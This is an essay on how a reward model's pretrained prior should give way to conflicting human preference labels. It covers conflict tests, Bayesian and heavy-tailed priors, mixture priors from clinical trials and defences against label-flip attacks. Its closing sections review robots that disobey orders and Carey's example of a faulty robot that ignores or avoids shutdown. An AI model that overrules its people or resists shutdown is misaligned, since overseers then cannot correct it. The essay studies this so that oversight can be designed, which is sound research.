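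In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), fine-tuning raised language models' accuracy from 60–75% to about 90% on questions whose premises added new information. When the premises contradicted what the models had already learned, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, and fine-tuning helped only slightly. These were reasoning questions, so the result doesn't show that reward models resist contrary labels in the same way.

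### Reweighting the labels and the penalty

In step 5, the tester retrains the model first with the class's labels at half and double weight, then with the penalty at half and double strength. Doubling a label's weight squares its likelihood. As with the beta prior in the previous section, the labels and the penalty conflict if strengthening one raises the predicted share and strengthening the other lowers it.

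The penalty has to pull towards the leaning under test. Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, so strengthening it would test the wrong prior. It is better to penalize distance from the weights of the model trained in step 2. That model has the leaning but wasn't trained on any labels from the class.

Even so, the penalty is only one of the things that keep a network from changing. If adjusting its strength has little effect, training may have been too short, or the base model may barely represent the user's hurry. Longer training would help with the first problem. To check for the second, the tester can see whether a simple classifier can identify users in a hurry from the base model's representation. Each of these comparisons requires a new training run, which ordinary power-scaling does not.

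### Patterns in the remaining errors

In step 6, the tester examines the labels that the final model still contradicts. For example, the model might contradict 150 of 1,000 labels, where 800 of the 1,000 came from younger raters and 200 from older ones. If those 150 were random slips and both groups were equally careful, about 120 would come from younger raters and 30 from older ones. A split of 90 and 60 would be very unlikely by chance if each label came from a different person. If people gave several labels each, the tester should instead shuffle raters between the groups many times, keeping each rater's labels together, and count how often a difference at least as large appears.

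Labels that cluster in one group may still be mistakes, because that group may have had worse instructions or less time. But a cluster rules out the simplest explanation, that mistakes are spread evenly, and shows the tester whom to ask again. Finding no cluster is also inconclusive, because people who share a sincere preference may not belong to the same recorded group.

Many datasets don't contain the information needed for this test. Anthropic's HH dataset comes from about 115 raters and doesn't record which of them gave each label, so a tester could look for clusters by topic but not by person or group. By contrast, according to *MixDPO* (2026), the PRISM dataset has over 1,500 raters with recorded backgrounds and values, and Community Alignment has 3,196 raters from several cultures.

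### When a prior has failed to yield

A reward model's prior has failed to yield if the labels conflict with it, those labels are reliable, and the score does not move as they accumulate. Evidence that the labels are reliable has to come from outside the model, such as from repeated judgments by the same people. The score counts as not moving if N keeps growing with the number of labels while scores in the control class follow their own labels.

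Each condition rules out a different innocent explanation. If the labels don't conflict with the prior, a score that doesn't move may be right. If the labels are mostly careless clicks, ignoring them is reasonable. If the score follows the labels, the prior was mistaken but has yielded, and more labels will correct it. Christian and colleagues found that differences between Gemma and Llama reward models persist, but this doesn't meet the definition, because probably few of the labels concerned the values they measured.

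### Robots that cannot explain a correction

The nearest working precedent comes from robotics. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies a robot arm that carries a cup while a person pushes the arm to correct its path. The robot has a fixed list of features the person might care about, such as the cup's distance from the table, and learns a weight for each. If the person wants the cup further from their body and that feature isn't on the list, an ordinary learning rule will attribute the push to a listed feature and change the wrong weight.

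To prevent this, the researchers estimate how efficiently the push changed the listed features:

β = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)],

where u is the turning force the person applied to the joints, u* is the smallest force that would have changed the listed features by the same amount, and k is the number of joints. For a seven-jointed arm and a push with a squared force of 10, β is 7 if 9.5 would have been enough and 0.5 if 3 would have been. A low β suggests that the person was trying to change something else, and the robot's weights then change very little. In a test with 12 people, this method reduced errors when the corrected feature was missing from the list, and made no significant difference when it was present.

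*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to full demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm all the way. The robot estimates β together with the person's objective, and a low β for every objective indicates that none of them explains the demonstration. For 10 of the 12 people who steered the cup away from a laptop, a listed feature, the robot estimated a high β. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, which was not a listed feature, β was low for every objective. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that the person wanted to avoid the laptop.

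A comparable check for reward models would replace σ(Δ) with σ(βΔ) and fit one β to each class of pairs. A β near 1 would mean that the margins match the votes, and a β near zero that they don't predict the votes. This would be a quick way to find classes worth testing, as long as the tester then collected new votes for step 3.

The robot's response to a correction it can't explain is less suitable for reward models. When β is zero, every objective explains the correction equally well, so the posterior equals the prior and the robot learns nothing. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot assisting a person could dismiss such a correction, while one working jointly with a person could stop and ask. For a reward model, dismissing reliable labels would be the failure the procedure is meant to detect, and asking would mean collecting more labels for the class. Bobu and colleagues also warn that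 a robot with a richer set of possible objectives is more likely to find one that roughly fits, and so to mistake a missing objective for slight noise. This matters for reward models because their networks can represent a very wide range of preferences.

### What Bayesian reward models detect

Some reward models already estimate their own uncertainty. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) place a normal prior centred on zero over the LoRA corrections to a pretrained model. A correction of zero leaves the pretrained weights unchanged, so the prior is in effect centred on the base model. After ordinary training, they use a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the trained corrections and makes it narrower where the loss curves more sharply. The approximation gives every score a variance, and they lower the scores of answers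 with high variance.

The variance penalty is meant to stop a chatbot from exploiting answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. In the tests, a larger reward model supplied the training labels and judged the results. The penalty reduced the decline in quality that occurs when a reward model picks the best of a very large number of answers. The tests didn't examine conflicts between the prior and human votes.

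The variance is unlikely to reveal such a conflict, as a simpler method in *RewardUQ* makes clear. This method keeps the base model frozen and puts a Bayesian scoring layer on top. If z is the representation of an answer and d is the difference between the representations of the two answers in a training pair, the uncertainty of the answer's score is

√(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = λI + Σ ddᵀ.

The sum covers all training pairs, and λ sets the strength of the prior. Reversing a label changes the sign of d but leaves ddᵀ unchanged, so the formula depends on which pairs people judged, not on which answers they chose. With a single feature, λ = 1 and 100 pairs whose answers differ by 1, the uncertainty of an answer with z = 1 is 0.10, whether raters split 90–10 or 40–60. The full Laplace formula gives more weight to pairs with margins near zero, so the labels affect it indirectly, but a large variance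 still doesn't indicate that the votes contradicted the prior.

This kind of uncertainty is still useful in step 1, because a high value shows that the training data contained few similar pairs. *RewardUQ* also counts confident errors, where the model picks the wrong answer and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores don't overlap. A tester could count these errors separately for each class to find the classes where a model is confidently wrong.

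The tester could also carry out step 2 by drawing random corrections from Yang and colleagues' prior, computing the margins and simulating votes, instead of training on five base models. But the developer chooses the width of the prior, and a poor choice would lead to false alarms or missed conflicts. The new scoring layer would also need its own prior.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, use a prior that has little to do with the base model's leanings. Their reward model describes each answer by a list of non-negative factors and multiplies each factor by a non-negative weight that is the same for all answers. Gamma priors push most factors and weights towards zero, so only a few determine the score. On test pairs where the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length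 and score fell from 0.49 for a standard reward model to 0.12. It also did better than the standard model when the researchers corrupted 10% to 40% of the training labels.

These results show that the prior can suppress misleading features and limit the damage from wrong labels, but not whether it also suppresses sincere preferences that depend on an uncommon factor. If only a few labels depend on whether the user is in a hurry, a prior that favours few factors may push that factor's weight to zero. Steps 4 and 6 would test this by adding more of those labels and checking whether the remaining errors still come from the same raters or topic.

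*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that updates a distribution over rewards from a few examples of what a user prefers. The conflict tests should apply more directly to this model because its prior is explicit. Its updating is conjugate, so a tester would need to compare the examples with the prior's predictions rather than rely on the posterior.

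## When the prior should yield

When a prior conflicts strongly with a set of labels, the shapes of the distributions largely determine which one the posterior follows. The analyst chooses those shapes before any labels arrive, and so determines, often without meaning to, whether the posterior will follow the model or the raters. Which it should follow depends on what the labels are about and how far the raters can be trusted.

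### Which source gives way

*Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of theory on what happens when the prior and the data conflict. With normal distributions, or conjugate ones such as the beta prior, the posterior falls between the prior and the data, sometimes at a value improbable under both. With heavy-tailed distributions, the posterior follows one source and wholly or partly discounts the other as the conflict grows. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (Gagnon, 2023) traces the idea to Bruno de Finetti in 1961 and the formal theory to Dawid in 1973, Hill in 1974 and O'Hagan in 1979.

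When the prior and the data conflict, the one with the heavier tails yields. A distribution has heavy tails if its density falls slowly far from the centre. Six units from the centre, a standard normal density is about 0.000000015 of its peak, while a standard Cauchy density, which falls roughly as the inverse square of the distance, is still 1/37 of its peak. A value six units away is therefore nearly ruled out under a normal prior but only surprising under a Cauchy prior.

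In *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models*, Gagnon (2025) starts with 20 points scattered around a straight line, then moves the last one further and further up. The fitted line follows that point if the model assumes normal errors, but stays with the other 19 if it assumes errors with a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution. The heavy-tailed assumption makes estimates less precise when there are no stray points. Gagnon also warns that the usual normal prior on the line's coefficients may conflict with the data.

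*Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes* (Andrade and Omey, 2012) describes heavy tails as a way to resolve conflicts in favour of whichever source the analyst finds more credible. Developers make the same kind of choice when they pick a loss function for preference labels. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a contrary label falls roughly as e^(−Δ) when the margin Δ is large. A normal prior falls faster still, so the label gives way, though it still moves the margin a little. If the loss allows for flipped labels, the probability of a contrary label never falls below the flip rate ε, so its tail levels off and is as heavy as a tail can be. A developer who combines such a loss with a firm normal prior has decided that people's labels will give way to the model's prior in a strong conflict, even if the aim was only to guard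 against careless clicks.

### A prior that yields to two labels

The opposite arrangement puts the heavy tail on the prior. Suppose that the prior on the margin between "Love" and "The universe" is a Cauchy distribution with centre 4 and scale 1. After n contrary labels, the most probable margin minimizes

n × log(1 + e^Δ) + log(1 + (Δ − 4)²).

The table compares this prior with a normal prior that has the same centre and a standard deviation of 1. The columns that allow for flips use ε = 0.1.

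| Labels | Normal prior, plain loss | Normal prior, flips allowed | Cauchy prior, plain loss | Cauchy prior, flips allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 contrary | 3.0 | 3.9 | −0.2 | 3.9 |
| 2 contrary | 2.2 | 3.7 | −1.6 | −1.3 |
| 7 contrary, 3 agreeing | 0.6 | 1.1 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

With the Cauchy prior and the plain loss, two unanimous contrary labels move the most probable margin from 4 to about −1.6, which gives "The universe" an 83% chance of winning. With the normal prior, it takes eight such labels to bring the margin to zero. When the vote is seven to three, the Cauchy prior leaves the margin close to −0.85, the value the votes alone would give.

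The drawback is that two careless labels have the same effect. If everyone prefers "Love" but 10% of labels are slips, both labels will be wrong for 1% of pairs. Allowing for flips in the loss as well gives some protection, because a single contrary label then leaves the margin at 3.9. But if the prior's centre were 6 instead of 4, two contrary labels would not move the margin either, whereas under the plain loss they would move it to −2.0. This is because the loss that allows for flips has a flat tail, which is heavier than the prior's Cauchy tail, so the prior outweighs the labels once the conflict between them is large enough.

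Ordinary training may not find the most probable margin. With the Cauchy prior and flips allowed, the posterior after two contrary labels has a second, lower peak at 3.9. Training that starts at a margin of 4 and moves it in small steps would stop at that peak until a fifth contrary label arrived.

Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi prove the corresponding result for yes-or-no data in *A Case for Robust Bayesian Priors with Applications to Clinical Trials* (2009). As the centre of a Cauchy prior on the log-odds moves away from the data, the posterior approaches the one that a uniform prior on the log-odds would give. In their textbook example, earlier experience suggests that about 20% of patients will respond to a drug, but 16 of 20 new patients do. A beta prior with the weight of data from 15 patients gives a posterior mean of 54%. With a Cauchy prior of matching centre and scale, the most probable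 log-odds correspond to a response rate of about 77%.

Their theorem requires at least one vote each way, so it covers the seven-to-three split but not the unanimous labels. With unanimous labels, the posterior under a Cauchy prior has such a long tail that it has no mean, so the table reports the most probable margin instead. *On the use of Cauchy prior distributions for Bayesian logistic regression* works out the general conditions under which the mean does not exist. The long tail is also a practical objection to the Cauchy prior. *Cauchy priors for logistic regression coefficients* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, no longer recommends it as the first-choice default, because very large coefficients are rarely plausible and a firmer prior often makes more sense.

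### Priors that are too narrow

A prior can conflict with the data because its centre is far from the values the data support or because it is much too narrow. Gagnon shows that heavy tails handle a distant centre better than excessive narrowness. In a regression with unknown error size, a Student's t prior with a distant centre still slightly influences the result, while the influence of a prior with even heavier tails can disappear completely. Neither distribution resolves the conflict if the prior is extremely narrow, so Gagnon proposes a prior that is normal in the middle and has constant tails.

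If the Cauchy prior in the example has a scale of 0.1 instead of 1, the most probable margin is still 4.0 after two contrary labels. A third moves it to −2.1, although training with small steps would keep the margin near 4 until the eleventh. With a normal prior whose standard deviation is 0.1, the margin would take 800 contrary labels to reach zero, so the heavy tail still helps a great deal. But for any fixed number of labels, a narrow enough Cauchy prior will keep the margin at 4.

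A developer could use the same shape when fine-tuning a network. The penalties described earlier grow with the square of the distance from the pretrained weights, as a normal prior implies. A Cauchy-shaped penalty would grow only logarithmically at large distances, so it would keep the weights near their pretrained values when the evidence is weak and constrain them little when it is strong. This would apply to every kind of evidence, including systematic rating errors.

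The theory doesn't guarantee that this would work in a reward model. O'Hagan and Pericchi caution that the proofs don't cover models as complex as those in routine use, and later work shows how a guarantee can fail outside simple cases. *On Asymptotic Outlier Rejection in Bayesian Mixed Poisson Regression Models* (Pia and Vanhatalo, 2026) studies models of counts that are provably robust to an extremely large count. In these models, an extremely large input, such as a corrupted satellite reading, still forces that input's estimated effect to zero. The choice of tails still deserves attention. When Pericchi and Pérez (2025) compared two general ways of fitting multilevel Bayesian models, the differences between them were small relative to the effect of the robust assumptions.

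### Mixing a firm prior with a vague one

Clinical trials often use results from earlier patients as a prior, and the new patients may turn out to be different. A robust mixture prior allows for this by combining an informative prior with a vague one. If w is the weight on the informative part, the weight after the data arrive is

w × m_inf / [w × m_inf + (1 − w) × m_vague],

where m_inf and m_vague are the probabilities that the two parts gave to the observed data. Whichever part predicted the data better gains weight.

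In *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies*, Menssen, Kneuer and colleagues (2026) mix a beta prior with a uniform one to reduce the number of animals in toxicology experiments. The same mixture suits votes. For example, the Beta(18, 2) prior, under which the expected share of people who prefer answer A is 90%, failed its conflict test when only 8 of 20 raters preferred A. It could be given a weight of 0.8, with the remaining 0.2 on a uniform prior.

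| Votes for A out of 20 | Weight on Beta(18, 2) afterwards | Posterior mean, mixture | Posterior mean, Beta(18, 2) alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 14 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.65 |

When the votes agree with the prior, using the mixture has almost no downside. With eight votes for A, the informative part gets almost no weight, and the estimate of 0.41 is close to the observed share of 0.40. The change is gradual, and at 12 votes the estimate still falls between the informative prior and the observed share.

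Menssen and colleagues interpret the weight on the vague part as the analyst's scepticism about the informative prior. This interpretation is natural for a share, where the uniform prior is an obvious vague choice. For a quantity with no upper or lower limit, such as a margin, the weight means little until the analyst specifies how vague that part is.

Suppose the labels give an estimated margin of −1 with a standard error of 0.5. The prior's informative part is normal with mean 4, standard deviation 1 and weight 0.8, and its vague part is normal with mean zero. If the vague part has a standard deviation of 10, the informative weight falls to 0.002. If its standard deviation is a million, the informative weight rises to 0.99. A distribution that wide gives so little probability to any particular result that the informative part still fits the labels better, despite predicting them badly.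 Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. An analyst who made the vague part extremely wide to be open-minded would therefore get a prior that hardly ever yields.

In *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2025) caution against using a very vague component in a mixture prior. Many trials use a component that carries as much information as a single patient. They found that with this choice, the component's centre can strongly affect both estimates and false positives. They also treat a posterior with two clearly separated peaks as a sign of unresolved conflict. For preference labels, that would be a reason to collect more votes, since an average between the peaks might not describe anyone's preferences.

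*On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues, 2026) shows that the single-patient choice also has a flaw. In a simulated trial with 50 control patients and a prior worth 100, an extreme conflict removed all the influence of the informative part, but the vague part still pulled the estimate towards its own centre. As a result, the false positive rate approached 100% as the control group's true average rose. The paper recommends a very wide vague part after all, with the weight chosen to match. In the margin example, keeping the informative weight at 0.002 with a standard deviation of a million requires a starting weight of about 0.00004, which would seem absurdly sceptical if taken literally as a degree of belief.

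### Discounting by a fixed amount

A power prior raises the likelihood of the earlier data to a power between 0 and 1. If the Beta(18, 2) prior came from 20 earlier votes, a power of 0.25 would turn it into Beta(4.5, 0.5), worth five votes. With 8 of 20 new votes for A, the posterior mean would be 0.50 instead of 0.65. For a normal prior, a power of 0.25 multiplies the variance by four, as a widening factor of κ = 4 does for pretrained weights. Because a fixed power doesn't depend on the new data, it loses useful information when the prior agrees with them and keeps some misleading information when the prior conflicts with them.

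This simplicity is a smaller handicap than it seems. *Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Extrapolation of Treatment Effects* (Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues, 2025) simulated trials based on six medical case studies, most of which used adult results to help estimate a drug's effect in children. When false positive rates were similar, fixed-power priors estimated effects about as well as adaptive methods. Commensurate priors, which estimate from the data how closely the old and new effects agree, best balanced accuracy with protection against conflict between the two, but no method was best on every measure.

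In drug trials with numerical summaries, procedures that first test for a difference and then either use or drop the earlier data often did poorly. A developer who drops a reward model's prior whenever the tail probability of a conflict test falls below 0.05 would be following a similar all-or-nothing rule. This result may not carry over to reward models, but it is a reason to investigate when the test indicates a conflict rather than drop the prior automatically.

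A referee of the 2009 paper by Fúquene and colleagues objected that someone who had built a prior carefully would want to investigate a conflict with the data, not have it resolved automatically. Fúquene and colleagues replied that analysts can report results under several priors, and that nobody knows their own beliefs well enough to specify a prior's tails. That reply is even stronger for a reward model, since nobody deliberately chose how firmly its pretrained leanings should hold.

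### Values, facts and the authority of raters

The mathematics can make either side yield. Gagnon assumes that the data can be trusted, and acknowledges that this is a strong assumption.

The case for the prior to yield is strongest on matters of value. If raters prefer a brief answer to a detailed one, no further fact about the two answers could show that they are wrong. A reward model's margin is a prediction of people's considered choices, so it is inaccurate when reliable labels contradict it. If the model keeps that margin anyway, its scores may fit some other standard of a good answer, but they no longer reflect these raters' preferences.

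One objection is that a few raters don't reliably represent the public. A base model has learned from the writing of millions of people, so it could predict what most of them want better than two labels do. Suppose that 30% of people prefer the brief answer and 10% of labels are mistakes. Two randomly chosen raters will then both be recorded as preferring the brief answer 12% of the time, and the Cauchy prior in the example would let those two labels outweigh the majority's preference. This is a good argument for giving the prior the weight of a moderate number of votes, but not for a prior that no number of votes can override. A developer could set the weight by checking how well the model has predicted votes on similar questions.

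Matters of fact are different because labels can be checked. If a rater prefers a false proof to a correct one, the reward model should still score the correct one higher. The better a model's record on checkable questions compared with its raters' record, the more weight its judgment deserves. This is the main justification for reward models trained without human labels.

Many labels reflect both a judgment of accuracy and a preference. Suppose a patient asks about a serious diagnosis, and a rater prefers a comforting answer that overstates the chances of recovery to an accurate but blunt one. The rater may have missed the error, or may have noticed it and valued the comfort more. A developer could ask raters about accuracy and preference separately, then have the reward model rely more on its prior for accuracy and more on the ratings for preference. This requires a separate label for each,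 and a way to set the prior's strength separately rather than once for the whole model.

Manipulated labels are another reason for the prior not to yield. The usual calculations assume that labels are independent, so a prior that yields to two honest raters also yields to one person with two accounts. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose a defence that doesn't depend on whether a label contradicts the model. In their simplified version of DPO, reversing a label changes its contribution to the gradient by a fixed amount, which depends only on how much the model's representations of the two answers differ. A developer can therefore calculate before training which labels would do the most damage if reversed. If an attacker can reverse at most K labels, the method removes the K pairs with the largest possible effect or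 gives them less weight.

The calculation gives the same result whichever answer won, so the method doesn't single out dissenters. It does some harm when all the labels are honest, because it discards pairs with very different answers, which may be among the most informative. Yang and colleagues bound this harm separately from the damage that remains after an attack. Their experiments suggest that removal helps most when the attacker has concentrated on those high-impact pairs.

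Finally, people can misjudge their own aims. A student who wants to learn may still prefer an answer that just completes the homework. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) warns that a system that treats human choices as rational may infer the wrong reward, because people have systematic biases. A reward model could draw assumptions about those biases from pretraining, but its estimate of what students want might only reflect its own bias. The student's judgment a month later would be better evidence. If it differs from the original label, there is reason to discount the label, and people still make the final judgment.

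### Robots that sometimes disobey

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) formalize the case for overruling people. At each step, a person orders a robot to take an action, and the robot decides whether to obey. Both want the same outcome, but only the person knows what is valuable. The robot knows which features of an action might matter and has to infer from the orders how much the person cares about each. The person sometimes gives a poor order, though serious mistakes are less likely than minor ones. In most of the analysis, an action at one step doesn't affect the next.

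Under these assumptions, the best robot acts on its average estimate of what the person values, given the prior and all the orders so far. On average, it does at least as well as a robot that always obeys. The two do equally well only when the best robot also always obeys, which is optimal only if the person never makes mistakes. Over time, the best robot learns to follow an order only when the order is the best choice. The more mistakes a person makes, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but the more slowly it learns.

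A robot that uses maximum likelihood, and so has no prior, will follow the first order if any set of values would make that order the best choice (provided the estimate can be large enough). A robot with a prior may not, because its prior can outweigh a single order. The assumed error rate doesn't affect the maximum-likelihood robot's actions, but if a robot with a prior overestimates how often the person makes mistakes, it gives its prior more weight and may disobey when it shouldn't. Overestimating the flip rate has a similar effect on a reward model with firm leanings.

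Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with the wrong list of features. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they should have, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Robots with missing features obeyed too little and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. A heavy-tailed prior wouldn't solve the problem of missing features. If the base model doesn't represent whether a user is in a hurry, no prior on the existing features will let the reward model learn what hurried users want.

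To detect missing features, Milli and colleagues have the robot obey unconditionally for a trial period. For each order, the robot checks whether a maximum-likelihood estimate from that order alone would lead it to take the ordered action. If it often would not, no weighting of the known features explains what the person wants, and the robot continues to obey. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and just as well when none were. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

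### When the prior over rewards is wrong

The guarantee that disobedience does no harm on average requires the robot's beliefs to be correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when they aren't. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows. Earlier work had argued that a robot uncertain about human values has a reason to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so is evidence about those values.

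In Carey's example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign and the robot calculates the value as 2 + 52θ. This gives either 2 or 54, both better than 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the person tells it about θ.

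In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. The resulting loss of 50 lowers the average outcome by 2.5, which is more than the best possible outcome of 2. A shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides whether to follow it, since the faulty robot expects to gain by continuing. If the command works automatically, the person can order the safe action and then shut the robot down if it disobeys. The average outcome is then 0.9.

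That solution fails if the robot can avoid the situation in which the command works. Carey considers compensating the robot, in its own estimate of reward, for whatever it loses by being shut down. Whether this works depends on small details. The robot accepts shutdown if it expects slightly less reward from avoiding the button, but not if it expects slightly more.

Carey accepts the earlier theorems but thinks their assumptions are too demanding for a safety mechanism, which has to work when something else has gone wrong. With only trivial changes to the example, the same problem arises if the error is in the prior instead of the reward formula. Carey argues that reasoning about every possible world and set of values is intractable, so designers will have to use approximations that may leave out the error that matters, such as a sign error.

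The trial period doesn't fully solve the problem either. Carey describes a robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the person's orders perfectly during the trial, then repeatedly takes the bad action. A reward model whose base model represents two different answers almost identically could also look accurate on a check that relies on that representation.

Carey recommends a small, separately verified component that can shut the system down even if its prior and reward are wrong, and a design that gives the system no incentive to remove that component. A reward model doesn't act or resist shutdown, but developers could apply the same principle to its training. They could decide in advance to keep labels confirmed by a retest, whatever the model's margin, and to have people review any class of questions where the model's scores disagree with those labels.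 This can work when the prior is wrong only if the model has no part in deciding which labels count as confirmed.
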